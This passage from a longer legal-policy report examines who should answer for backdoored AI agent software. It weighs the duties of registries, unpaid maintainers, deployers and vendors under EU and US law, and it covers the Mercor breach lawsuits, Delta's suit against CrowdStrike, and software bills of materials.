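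The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 limits other claims. Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for content that its users store if it doesn't know the content is illegal and, for damages, isn't aware of facts that make the illegality obvious. Once it knows, it has to remove the content quickly to stay protected. Article 8 prevents governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, and under Article 7 a host doesn't lose its protection just because it scans voluntarily. PyPI would argue that it acted quickly when it quarantined LiteLLM 72 minutes after the first report, and it would probably win.

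The exemption may not cover every registry. It applies to services normally provided for payment, and lawyers could dispute whether that includes a registry that runs on donations. It also does not cover a copy that an intruder swapped in, because Article 6 applies to content provided by a user of the service. The attacker in October wrote to Cursor's cache without going through the marketplace as a publisher, so Cursor would have trouble claiming the exemption.

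### Section 230 and the small print

American registries have stronger legal protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Green v. America Online* (2003), a federal appeals court applied it to software, rejecting a claim over a program that another user had sent to freeze the plaintiff's computer. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), an appeals court used the statute to block claims over a fake cryptocurrency wallet in the App Store, although Apple reviews apps before listing them. The protection didn't extend to claims about Apple's own statements that the store was safe.

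An American host, unlike a European one, usually keeps this protection after someone reports the content to it. A registry that left a backdoored agent online for a week after the first report could still argue that the victim was suing it over a publisher's decision.

Section 230 doesn't cover a company's own conduct, though that is hard to separate from publishing. A claim that npm should have spotted malicious code in Cline's release is a complaint about publishing, so the statute probably blocks it. A claim that npm gave a stranger the right to publish someone else's package, as the flaw Bloom found allowed, concerns npm's own login system and has a better chance. Victims of the October attack could likewise argue that they are suing Cursor for leaving a credential exposed, not for publishing an extension. They would still face the economic loss rule.

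Free registries' terms of service also typically offer the service "as is" and exclude or tightly limit the registry's liability. Microsoft's licence for VS Code has long limited users to five dollars in direct damages, including for claims about third-party applications. A company that spent $20,000 cleaning its laptops would have little reason to sue for that amount.

Such clauses protect registries less than they appear to. Someone who installs a package from the command line sees no terms, and American courts often refuse to enforce terms that a user had no fair notice of. The clauses are weaker still against European consumers, for the reasons that apply to makers' terms. They are more likely to hold against publishers and paying customers, who have created accounts.

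### The registries' reply

The registries' first defence is that they receive too many packages for people to review. If somebody spent half an hour reading each of npm's 30,000 daily packages, npm would need nearly 1,900 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. Automated checks are cheaper, but they burden honest publishers. npm now requires the makers of legitimate security tools, such as penetration-testing tools and code obfuscators (npm, 2026), to declare that their packages can resemble malware. OpenSourceMalware objects that no attacker will make this declaration.

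Some registries have much less money than others to pay claims. GitHub can draw on Microsoft's resources, but the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit that runs PyPI, had a budget of about $5 million and 14 staff in 2025. If 1,000 companies had each recovered $20,000 from it for the March LiteLLM attack, the total would have been $20 million, four times that annual budget. In October 2025 the foundation withdrew its application for a $1.5 million US government grant, which would have funded tools to check every upload to PyPI in advance, because it would not accept a condition about diversity programmes. Anthropic agreed in January 2026 to give it $1.5 million over two years. Open VSX, which supplied Cursor with clean copies, also depends on a non-profit, the Eclipse Foundation.

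A registry that had to pay for the harm caused by every malicious upload would accept fewer uploads. It might charge fees, demand identity documents or admit only established companies. OpenClaw began as one programmer's side project and might not have got in. Some developers would then install software straight from code repositories, where no registry can scan or quarantine a release.

This is a good argument against making registries liable for what strangers upload, but not against making them liable for their own mistakes. A registry can check who is publishing, serve the same file that the publisher uploaded and act on credible reports without reviewing the contents of 30,000 packages a day. npm's flaw with recycled names and Cursor's altered cache were both failures of this kind, and the operators could pay for them without turning away new publishers.

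## The view that unpaid maintainers should not answer

Unpaid maintainers write much of the software on those registries. A maintainer publishes a small library, and years later companies they have never heard of ship it inside their agents. If an attacker steals the maintainer's publishing token and adds a backdoor, customers looking for someone to blame will find the maintainer's name on the release.

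The argument against holding unpaid maintainers liable is that they usually get nothing in return for their work. A company that sells a harness can raise its price to cover claims, but a maintainer who gives software away can't. Insurers sell professional cover to freelance programmers, but they tend to base the premium on turnover and clients, and a maintainer has no turnover and doesn't know who the users are. Victims would also gain very little from a claim, because no hobbyist could pay the clean-up costs of hundreds of companies.

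Maintainers who understood the risk might also stop publishing. Critics raised this fear about the first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act, according to TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act*. The fear is hard to test because no well-known judgment has made an unpaid maintainer pay for a backdoor. But it is plausible, since someone who earns nothing from a package loses little by deleting it.

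### What the licences disclaim

Open-source licences already put this bargain in writing. The MIT licence provides the software "as is", without any warranty, and excludes the authors' liability for any claim. The Apache licence, which covers Cline, has similar terms, except where the law requires otherwise, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. It also lets anyone who passes the software on sell a warranty for it, but only on their own behalf, so a company that does this can't commit the original author to the warranty.

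Licence disclaimers don't protect maintainers from every claim. They bind people who take the software under the licence, so they don't bind someone whose private messages leak from a company's backdoored server. In many countries, a disclaimer can't exclude liability for deliberate harm. A maintainer who relies on one still has to answer the lawsuit, which may mean hiring a lawyer.

Some legal systems would limit maintainers' liability even without a disclaimer. Under German law, a donor is liable only for intent or gross negligence, and German lawyers commonly treat free software as close to a gift. On that view, a hobbyist whose token leaked through a reputable security scanner would probably not be liable.

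### When open-source software counts as commercial

The Cyber Resilience Act covers open-source software only when somebody supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Under Recital 18, this excludes software its maker doesn't monetise, no matter how often new versions come out or who paid for the development. To qualify as open source, software needs a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and its source code must be available to everyone, not just paying customers.

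The duties apply to whoever publishes the software and controls its releases. The law firm Linklaters notes that technical permission to change the code isn't enough to give someone these duties. A volunteer who fixes a bug in Cline therefore doesn't take them on, and neither does a volunteer whose stolen account lets an attacker in.

The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) applies the commercial test to 21 examples involving open source. According to Orrick, the final July version keeps the main distinctions. The table shows the draft's approach.

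| What the publisher does | Commercial supply? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Charges for the software or some of its features | Yes | The publisher becomes a manufacturer |
| Offers almost the same code in free and paid editions | Only the paid edition | The two count as separate products |
| Gives the software away and sells other services through it | Yes | One example is a free VPN app whose users can buy access to more servers |
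| Makes users hand over personal data for advertising | Yes | Data used only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability doesn't count |
| Gives the software away and sells optional training | No | Users can have the software without the training |
| Accepts donations | Usually not | It does count if only donors get current versions or security fixes |
| Takes a company's money to add a feature | No | The feature must be free for everyone |
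| Earns money as a non-profit and spends it all on its mission | No | This holds even for a browser that search engines pay |

The Commission's draft guidance is more lenient on donations than the law it interprets. Recital 15 lists donations that exceed the cost of the software as a possible sign of commercial activity. The draft would accept such a surplus if the maintainer isn't trying to make a profit, and it counts reasonable living expenses as costs. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, so a maintainer whose donations exceed costs is relying on the Commission's leniency. The guidance won't formally apply until the Commission has adopted it in every EU language, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*.

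If an individual sells a paid edition and gives away a free one, the free edition is outside the Act. A company that does the same has duties for both, though those for the free edition are light. This is awkward for a successful hobbyist, who might set up a company to protect personal savings from lawsuits and so take on duties under the Act.

### Open-source stewards

Those light duties apply to open-source stewards, a role the Act created for organisations that support free software without selling it. A steward is a legal person that systematically supports particular open-source software meant for commercial use and ensures its viability. Some stewards are foundations, and others are companies that publish a library they also use in their own products.

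Under Article 24, a steward has to write a security policy that encourages developers to handle vulnerabilities properly. It also has to cooperate with the authorities and show them the policy on request. Its reporting duties depend on how it supports the project. Under the draft guidance, a steward that only manages a project's brand, events and donations doesn't have to report anything. If it provides infrastructure, such as code hosting or signing keys, it must report severe incidents that affect those systems. If its engineers work on the software, it must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

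The European Commission confirms on its open-source page that stewards don't pay fines. An authority that finds a breach can only require the steward to correct it. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) removed any doubt about this by correcting the paragraph numbers in Article 64's exemptions for stewards and for small manufacturers that miss the 24-hour deadline.

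Article 24 applies from December 2027, so on a literal reading stewards don't have to report yet, although manufacturers have had to since September 2026.

The duty to report an attack can depend on whether a company is a steward or a manufacturer. LiteLLM is probably both, because it gives away one version of its gateway and sells a private enterprise release. In October only the free version carried malware, and as the steward of that version LiteLLM probably had no duty to report. But a manufacturer must also report an incident that *could* have put malicious code into its product, and the attacker held a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. If LiteLLM keeps the enterprise code in that organisation and sells the release in the EU, it probably had to report the incident.

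#### Complaints about the role

The Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group, welcomed the final guidance but complained that the Commission had not exempted organisations that give a project only incidental support. If a company lends a project a build server and occasionally reviews its code, its lawyers may worry that an authority will call it a steward, and the simplest way to avoid that is to stop helping.

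That company has a good answer in the wording of the Act, because a steward must support the software systematically and ensure its viability. Being wrong would also have few consequences, since there are no fines. Classifying its projects may be a bigger nuisance. Under the draft, an organisation has to decide separately for each project whether it is a manufacturer, a steward or neither, so a company with 300 public projects has 300 decisions to make. Most will be easy, but the company has to keep them up to date as its business changes.

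### Who pays when a company builds in free code

Article 2 of the EU's Product Liability Directive similarly excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under Recital 15, a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects in the software, but its developer is not.

Suppose a company sells a household agent that contains a volunteer's calendar library, and a backdoored version of the library deletes a family's photographs. The family can claim from the company, but the company can't recover the money from the volunteer under the Directive, and the licence rules out most other claims. This seems fair because the company chose the library, saved the cost of writing it and decided when to update it. The Biden administration also argued in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy that responsibility shouldn't fall on the open-source developer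 of a component in a commercial product.

If the family had installed the volunteer's program directly, they would have no company to claim from. National negligence law might still allow a claim against the volunteer, who may have been careful and probably has little money. The family would most likely bear the loss. This is the main drawback of the exemption, and it will grow if people start running hobbyists' agents at home.

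The Commission's guidance applies only to the Cyber Resilience Act, so a court applying the Directive might still decide that a company's free edition is part of its business because it attracts customers to the paid one. The company would then be strictly liable under the Directive, even though it is only a lightly regulated steward under the Act.

### Four cases

A hobbyist who publishes a free agent skill is outside both laws. In a nearly identical example from the draft, an individual puts a library on a public package repository with a link for donations, and a manufacturer builds it into a product. Neither the individual nor the repository has any duties under the Act. The hobbyist's position would change if the skill steered users towards a service the hobbyist sells.

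Some hobbyists never add a licence, so their skills aren't open source under the Act's definition. The Act still doesn't apply to these skills, because it covers only commercial supply, whatever the licence. Someone who publishes a malicious skill for free is also exempt, but that person has committed a crime, and criminal law is the better way to deal with it.

Cline is harder to classify. Its code is open source, but a venture-backed company controls the releases and has sold a paid plan to businesses. The company is the manufacturer of the paid version and probably of the free one too, because people who use the free version have also been able to buy access to AI models through a Cline account. This resembles the VPN app whose users can buy more servers. Without the sales of model access, the company would be the steward of the free version.

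The classification as manufacturer or steward would matter if the February attack happened again after December 2027. A manufacturer would have to report it, because an outsider had put unauthorised code on users' machines through its product. A steward would have to report only an incident that affected systems it provides for development. The Cline attacker used a stolen token on npm, which belongs to GitHub, so a steward might argue that its own systems were not affected.

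A lab's open-source command-line agent is easier to classify. OpenAI publishes the code of Codex CLI under the Apache licence, and the tool is free to download. Most people use it with a ChatGPT subscription or pay OpenAI for the model by usage. OpenAI therefore uses the tool to sell another service, which makes it a manufacturer with the full duties and potential fines. The tool also works with other companies' models, but this would be a weak defence because Recital 15 concerns an intention to monetise and doesn't require every user to pay. The Directive probably applies too, since OpenAI supplies the tool as part of its business. A volunteer who copied the code and published a free version under another name would be in the same position as the hobbyist.

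OpenClaw began as programmer Peter Steinberger's personal project. In February 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. Its classification under the Act depends on who controls the releases. If an independent non-profit foundation controls them and spends all its earnings on its mission, it doesn't count as a commercial supplier and is probably a steward. Donations from OpenAI wouldn't change that, because the Act disregards how developers finance their work. If OpenAI controlled the releases and used OpenClaw to sell access to its models, OpenAI would be the manufacturer. If Steinberger kept control and earned nothing from the project, OpenClaw would have neither a manufacturer nor a steward.

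Having a non-profit foundation run a project has a drawback for users. A consumer who lost files because of a backdoored OpenClaw release probably couldn't claim compensation from the foundation under the Directive. If the backdoor was in a hobbyist's skill, the consumer couldn't claim from the hobbyist either.

### One maintainer, millions of machines

None of these tests depends on how many people rely on the software. In September 2025 a phishing email fooled one npm maintainer, Josh Junon, and the attackers published malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. In 2024 a contributor added a backdoor to XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, after spending about two years winning the trust of its sole maintainer. An engineer noticed that logins took half a second longer and found the backdoor before it had reached most machines.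 It does seem odd that a company with 50 customers has to meet security rules when a person in Junon's position doesn't.

Making unpaid maintainers liable would probably not make anyone safer. An open-source licence lets anybody use the software, so a maintainer can't turn users away when the risk grows. The maintainer of XZ Utils was short of time and under pressure to hand over some of the work, which is how the attacker got in. A threat of lawsuits would have given him another reason to hand the project to a willing stranger.

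The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to check the free components they build into their products. This puts the cost on those who can pay, but XZ Utils could have passed most of the suggested checks, and so could LiteLLM in March.

These companies cannot always rely on a steward either. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, says in its guide to the role that not every project needs a steward. A project run by one person may be vital to thousands of companies and have no organisation behind it.

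The Act offers one way to help such projects, which is that the Commission can set up voluntary programmes to assess the security of open-source software. According to Recital 21, companies that use a component could pay for its assessment, though nothing obliges them to. An assessor might have noticed that XZ Utils depended on one overstretched person. Such an assessment would be more useful to the maintainer than a security policy to fill in.

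There is still a case for holding a volunteer liable for extreme carelessness, such as knowingly leaving a stolen publishing token active for weeks, and the German rule on gifts would allow it. In most such cases, though, the registry could act more quickly by suspending the maintainer's publishing rights. Victims would lose little by not suing, because damages against someone with no money are worth almost nothing.

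## The view that whoever installs the agent should answer

A hobbyist usually can't pay and an American registry is usually immune, so victims tend to turn to the organisation that installed the agent. In March thieves took personal data from Mercor, an AI recruiting company that used LiteLLM. The people affected sued Mercor first, and most had probably never heard of LiteLLM.

The argument for holding such a company (the deployer) responsible is mainly about control. The company chooses whether to use an agent and which one, decides which files and accounts the agent can reach, and gains from its work. It can also pin versions, fixing the exact release of each component so that nothing new arrives until someone approves it. PyPI estimated that at least half of LiteLLM installations didn't fetch the newest version, so this fairly ordinary precaution probably protected many companies from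 the March attack.

A deployer can also isolate the agent on a machine that holds only the passwords the job needs. Suppose two firms installed the malicious LiteLLM. One ran it on a test server that held a single key with a $50 spending limit, and lost at most $50. The other ran it on a server whose credentials opened a store of passport scans, and lost far more because of how it had set up its own systems. The makers of LiteLLM couldn't have known what was on either server.

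The deployer also has a relationship with the people who get hurt. Customers and workers give the deployer their data because it asks, and they know whom to sue.

### What vendors' contracts leave with the customer

Agent vendors' standard terms already leave most losses with the deployer. The table shows the liability limits in the standard terms Anthropic and OpenAI used in 2025. Claude Code can fall under either set of Anthropic's terms, depending on the account type.

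| Terms | Most the vendor owes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | $120 for someone paying $20 a month |
| OpenAI, consumer | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is more | $240 for someone paying $20 a month |
| Anthropic, commercial | Twelve months' fees | $60,000 for a company paying $5,000 a month |
| OpenAI, business | Twelve months' fees, unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted wilfully | $60,000 for a company paying $5,000 a month |

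The business terms also exclude most indirect losses, such as lost profits. If a backdoored harness shut down an online shop for a week, the shop generally couldn't claim for the missed sales, and the cap would limit what it could claim for other losses. Both companies promise to defend business customers against copyright claims, but their standard terms contain no similar promise about tampered releases.

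These caps also limit what a deployer can recover from its vendor when it has to compensate other people. If a company pays its vendor $60,000 a year and its customers win $3 million in damages, the company can pass on at most $60,000, or 2%. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the head of the security company ImmuniWeb, told the trade magazine Security Management that most security vendors' contracts also exclude or cap such damages, which can leave a customer with only "a nominal victory in court".

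### The deployer's legal duties

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts its main duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. After a breach, the controller has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the controller must tell them too.

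Processors, which are companies that handle data on a controller's behalf, also have some duties. A lab is usually a processor if a business customer's agent sends personal data to its model. But a company that only writes software for others to run is neither a controller nor a processor. This applies to Berrie AI, the company behind LiteLLM, when a customer runs the free version on its own servers. If data is stolen through that version, the GDPR therefore gives victims a claim against the deployer but not against Berrie AI.

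Under Article 82, victims can claim for distress as well as lost money. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that had exposed millions of people's data. It held that the agency has to prove its security was appropriate, though a successful hack doesn't prove that it was poor. It also held that a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough for compensation. A company that let a coding agent run beside its customer database would have to justify that choice in court, and a victim wouldn't need to know how the agent worked.

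The NIS2 Directive, an EU law on the security of essential services, covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital infrastructure. Article 21 requires them to manage the risks from their direct suppliers and to consider how securely those suppliers develop software. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are much the same as under the Cyber Resilience Act. Senior managers must approve the security measures and can be personally liable for failures. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

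The word "direct" limits what these organisations must check. A hospital that buys an agent has to consider the agent's vendor. LiteLLM might be a component inside that agent, and Trivy, the scanner that leaked LiteLLM's publishing token, would be a step further away. The hospital could meet the duty and still receive the March backdoor.

American deployers' duties come mostly from the states. California lets residents claim roughly $100 to $800 each when poor security allows thieves to take certain unencrypted personal data, whether or not they can prove a loss. A newer California law, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. A deployer therefore can't defend itself by arguing that its agent chose a malicious package by itself, though it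 could still blame the package's author.

### The Mercor lawsuits

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. On 31 March 2026 it disclosed a breach, which it linked to LiteLLM. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, a site for compliance staff, the allegedly stolen data included a 211-gigabyte user database, 939 gigabytes of source code and about three terabytes of files, among them video interviews and passports. Meta paused its work with Mercor.

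In a notice filed in Massachusetts, Mercor confirmed that an intruder had downloaded data from its systems, and offered those affected two years of free credit monitoring. In its defence, Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack and that it had moved promptly to contain the damage.

Contractors began suing the day after the disclosure. Bindley (2026), in the Wall Street Journal, counted at least seven proposed class actions by 22 April. The claims in most of the early California cases include negligence, breach of an implied contract and invasion of privacy, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Nobody has proved any of the allegations.

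Lisa Gill, who wants to represent more than 40,000 people, alleges that Mercor didn't require a second login factor, encrypt sensitive data, restrict access to it, watch for suspicious activity or change passwords regularly. If true, this weakens Mercor's defence considerably. The LiteLLM attack could have given thieves a credential at thousands of companies, but it doesn't explain why one stolen credential would open so much of Mercor's data. NaTivia Esson's claim is about trusting Mercor with her personal details, which she says she sent on a tax form each time she took new work from March 2025 to March 2026.

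Another suit, *Ananthula v. Mercor*, takes a different route by relying partly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on companies that compile reports about people. Hausfeld, the law firm that filed the suit on 21 April, bases this claim on the allegation, made on its page *Mercor Data Breach*, that Mercor used AI to score candidates and built employment profiles that they couldn't see or correct. A company that wilfully breaks this law can owe each person $100 to $1,000 without proof of loss, which would be $4 million to $40 million for 40,000 people.

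#### White and Beltran

The suit by Heidi White and Kristen Beltran, in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, goes further up the supply chain, naming Mercor, Berrie AI, a compliance firm called Delve and ten unidentified AI companies. White and Beltran allege that the unidentified companies trained models on material that Mercor had collected partly by taking screenshots of contractors' computers, a claim that has little to do with the backdoor.

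The allegations against Delve concern the SOC 2 and ISO 27001 security certificates that LiteLLM had obtained through it. White and Beltran allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports from identical templates, with the auditors' conclusions written before customers had supplied any evidence. After the attack, LiteLLM dropped Delve and said it would seek new certificates through a competitor. White and Beltran treat this as an admission that the old certificates were inadequate, but a company might well do the same just to reassure its customers.

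The claim against Delve is indirect because Mercor wasn't a Delve customer. White and Beltran have to show that LiteLLM's certificates were false, that Mercor relied on them, and that an honest audit would have prevented the theft. The last looks hardest to prove, because although an auditor might have noticed that the security scanner in LiteLLM's build could read the publishing token, many honest audits would have missed it. Texas courts also generally allow claims over careless professional statements only from people the speaker knew or intended would rely on them. The contractors relied on Mercor and probably never saw a LiteLLM certificate.

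Their claim against Berrie AI is stronger. LiteLLM's licence doesn't bind the contractors, because they never used the software. Berrie AI can still argue that it owed no duty to strangers, that criminals caused the loss and that it was reasonable to run a respected scanner. The contractors can answer the last point by asking why the scanner had access to the publishing token.

#### Arbitration and the likely payout

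Mercor may try to keep its contractors out of court. ClaimsHero, a law firm advertising for clients, says Mercor's Worker Agreement sends disputes to JAMS, a private arbitration service, and the firm is bringing individual claims there. In June, Mercor asked for arbitration in a separate Texas suit over whether it had misclassified workers as contractors (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). That plaintiff is also called White.

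Requests to send claims to arbitration succeed when people have clearly agreed to the terms. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Breach Litigation Over Staff Data Leak Sent to Arbitration* (2025) reports that a judge sent Tesla workers' claims over stolen data to arbitration because their contract adopted the JAMS rules. Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL* reports that the lending site LendingTree could not force arbitration over a breach at Snowflake, its cloud storage supplier. The appeals court found that the design of LendingTree's websites had prevented real agreement to the terms. Contractors who signed a Worker Agreement are in a position closer to that of the Tesla workers. People who applied to Mercor but never signed may have a better chance of staying in court, and Berrie AI and Delve can't automatically rely on an agreement they didn't sign.

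Arbitration can be expensive for the company, which often pays most of the fees for each case. If 5,000 contractors filed claims and each claim cost Mercor $2,000 in fees, it would owe $10 million before anyone decided whether it had been careless.

A class settlement might cost less. ComplianceHub.Wiki cites a survey of data breach settlements from 2018 to 2021 in which typical payouts were $1 to $5 a person. At $5 each, 40,000 contractors would receive $200,000 in total. Mercor would probably pay more than that, because people can't replace a stolen face scan or Social Security number as easily as a password. Still, the breach doesn't seem to have put investors off. In *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd*, Nieva (2026) reported in July that Mercor was seeking $500 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation before the breach.

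As of early December 2026, no settlement or ruling on fault appears to be public in any of the data breach suits.

#### Suing the supplier instead

Victims don't always sue the company they dealt with. In November a former Uber driver, Michal Komorski, sued only Fireworks, the AI company whose leaked key also began the break-in at Cursor. He alleges that an intruder used compromised credentials to access images of drivers' licences stored by Fireworks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026). He may have left Uber out because its agreements with drivers have usually required arbitration. If so, the deployer's contract led him to sue its supplier instead.

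Suppliers are not easy to sue either. Victims of a breach at the software company Accellion won the right to sue as a class, but only for nominal damages. Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit* reports that a judge refused to expand the classes.

### Delta and the faulty update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective automatic update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, put its loss at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October. Nobody had tampered with the update, but the lawsuit raises the same question of who should answer for an update the customer didn't choose.

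CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's long recovery on the airline's outdated systems and refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. An agent vendor could make a similar argument against a customer that had left passwords all over its machines.

In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta proceed with much of its case against CrowdStrike, Reuters reported in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta had argued that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. Ellerbe has not decided whether this is true, but she ruled that, if it is, it could amount to gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*.

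Accounts of the ruling differ. The aviation news service ch-aviation says every claim survived except two that Delta had withdrawn. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says the judge threw out the claims for fraud, product liability and deceptive practices. Both say the claims for gross negligence and computer trespass survived.

The trespass claim is the most relevant to agents that update themselves. CrowdStrike says its subscription agreement allowed it to access and update Delta's systems. Delta says CrowdStrike installed the update without Delta's knowledge or consent. If Delta wins on this point, accepting a vendor's terms won't always count as consenting to whatever the vendor later installs. A harness maker would still have a better defence than CrowdStrike if it told users about automatic updates and let users turn them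 off.

The gross negligence claim matters because the contract caps damages. Courts often refuse to apply such caps to gross negligence, but it isn't clear that this court will. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects Delta to receive a few million dollars at most, according to the news site 2LT. If Delta received $5 million, it would bear 99% of its loss.

Delta has also had to answer to its passengers. The US transport department classed the delays as within the airline's control, according to the Wikipedia article *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*. In January 2026 a federal judge allowed passengers to revive some dismissed claims (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). Delta's own case against CrowdStrike had produced no publicly reported verdict or settlement by early December.

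A deployer suing over a backdoored agent would have a harder case than Delta, because a thief wrote the harmful code and the vendor never meant to release it. The deployer would have to point to an earlier lapse by the vendor, such as LiteLLM's failure to revoke its leaked master key before the October attack, which a court might consider grossly negligent.

### Updates that nobody can inspect

The case for holding deployers responsible is much stronger for a company with an IT department than for a person with a laptop. Claude Code's updates come as a compiled program that users can't usefully read. Even if the code were readable, checking three releases a week for two hours each would take a freelancer about 300 hours a year. Checking the publisher's name wouldn't have exposed the tampered extension in October, and turning off updates would also have kept out security fixes.

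Isolating the agent is a fairer thing to ask of installers, because it works without anyone reading the code. A company can reasonably set up a separate machine for its agents and give them keys with limited permissions. An individual can do this only if they know that the risk exists and how to separate one program from the rest of the computer. A vendor that tells people to install an agent with a single command can hardly expect most of them to know that.

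Outsiders have an even stronger complaint, since they made none of the decisions. Mercor's contractors signed an agreement with Mercor, but they didn't choose LiteLLM or decide what it could access. Patients whose records a hospital's agent exposes may not know the hospital has an agent. They have accepted no cap on damages, so it seems right that they can claim the full amount from the company that held their data.

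This company should not necessarily bear the whole loss in the end. A cap on the vendor's liability is easier to defend when it covers only the customer's own losses, such as a week of missed sales, than when it stops the customer from recovering what it owes others for harm the vendor's carelessness caused. A bank that spends millions on agents can negotiate a higher limit for data breaches, but a ten-person firm usually has to accept the standard terms. If the vendor's carelessness exposes the data of the firm's clients, the firm may owe them far more than it can recover from the vendor.

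## The case for mandatory ingredient lists, and what they show about an agent

A ten-person firm can't protect itself from software it doesn't know it is running. Many of the companies that received LiteLLM's malicious releases in March had never chosen LiteLLM, because another package had installed it. Some people therefore think the law should require transparency before it assigns blame. Until a company knows which components its agents contain and where they came from, it can't tell whether an attack reached it or whom to sue.

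The usual proposal is to require software makers to provide a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components. An SBOM is comparable to the ingredient list on a food label, because the maker knows what it put in or can easily find out, while a customer would have to take the product apart. The main reason to make SBOMs compulsory is that few makers will volunteer a list that reveals a five-year-old library.

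Receiving an SBOM also creates responsibilities. Suppose a hospital's SBOM includes the malicious version of LiteLLM, and the hospital reads PyPI's warning but changes no passwords for a week. A court would probably hold the hospital responsible for much of what the thieves did in that week, whereas without the list it could plead ignorance. A buyer who collects SBOMs and never reads them may be worse off in court than one who never asked for them.

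### What an SBOM contains

In July the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and partners in 13 other countries set out what a good list should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) describes an SBOM as "a nested inventory", because each component can have components of its own. According to *CISA Releases 2026 Minimum SBOM Elements*, a blog post from the software company FOSSA, the 2021 version listed seven items of data: the supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationship, author and time.

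The new version adds each component's licence and its fingerprint. The author should also sign the list and record whether they made it before, during or after the build. If information is missing, the author has to say whether they don't know it or are withholding it. Every release needs a new list, so a harness with three releases a week would need about 150 lists a year, which a build system can generate automatically.

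CISA names two widely used formats for ingredient lists. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, grew out of the need to track software licences, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, was first made for security work. Programs can read both, and CISA advises buyers to accept either. The table shows part of a list for an imaginary harness, Acme Agent. The LiteLLM fingerprint in it is the first part of the real fingerprint for that version.

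| Component | Version | Identifier | Included by | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acme-agent | 4.2.0 | pkg:pypi/acme-agent@4.2.0 | Nothing, as this is the product | 7c1e90ab… |
| litellm | 1.82.6 | pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.6 | acme-agent | 164a3ef3… |
| httpx | 0.28.1 | pkg:pypi/httpx@0.28.1 | litellm | Unknown |

A program can use the identifier to check each component against a database of bad versions. LiteLLM is a top-level dependency, which means Acme chose it directly, while httpx is included because LiteLLM requires it. The table does not show which model the agent uses or which instructions it follows.

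### Who has to provide one

American policy on SBOMs began with Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021, a few months after the discovery of the SolarWinds attack. The order led to the 2021 list of minimum elements and required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, to make them follow government guidance on secure software. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), OMB responded with memos in 2022 and 2023 that directed agencies to obtain attestations, in which suppliers vouched for their own development practices. The memos let each agency decide whether to ask for an SBOM as well, so even at its strictest the policy didn't require one from every supplier.

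The Trump administration cancelled the attestation rule on 23 January 2026. It had already dropped a plan to write the attestations into federal purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) called the old rules "unproven and burdensome" and criticized them for ignoring insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software. They may write contracts that require a current SBOM on request, and for a cloud service they should ask for a list of what is running.

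Suppliers were less hostile to the form than the memo suggests. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner writes that SAFECode, the industry group he runs, didn't find it especially burdensome and worried more that it covered only some of the recommended practices. A supplier with a mature security programme would almost certainly have passed. OMB has a better case for calling the form "unproven", since a supplier's word about its practices is weak evidence. LiteLLM held two security certificates when attackers stole its publishing token.

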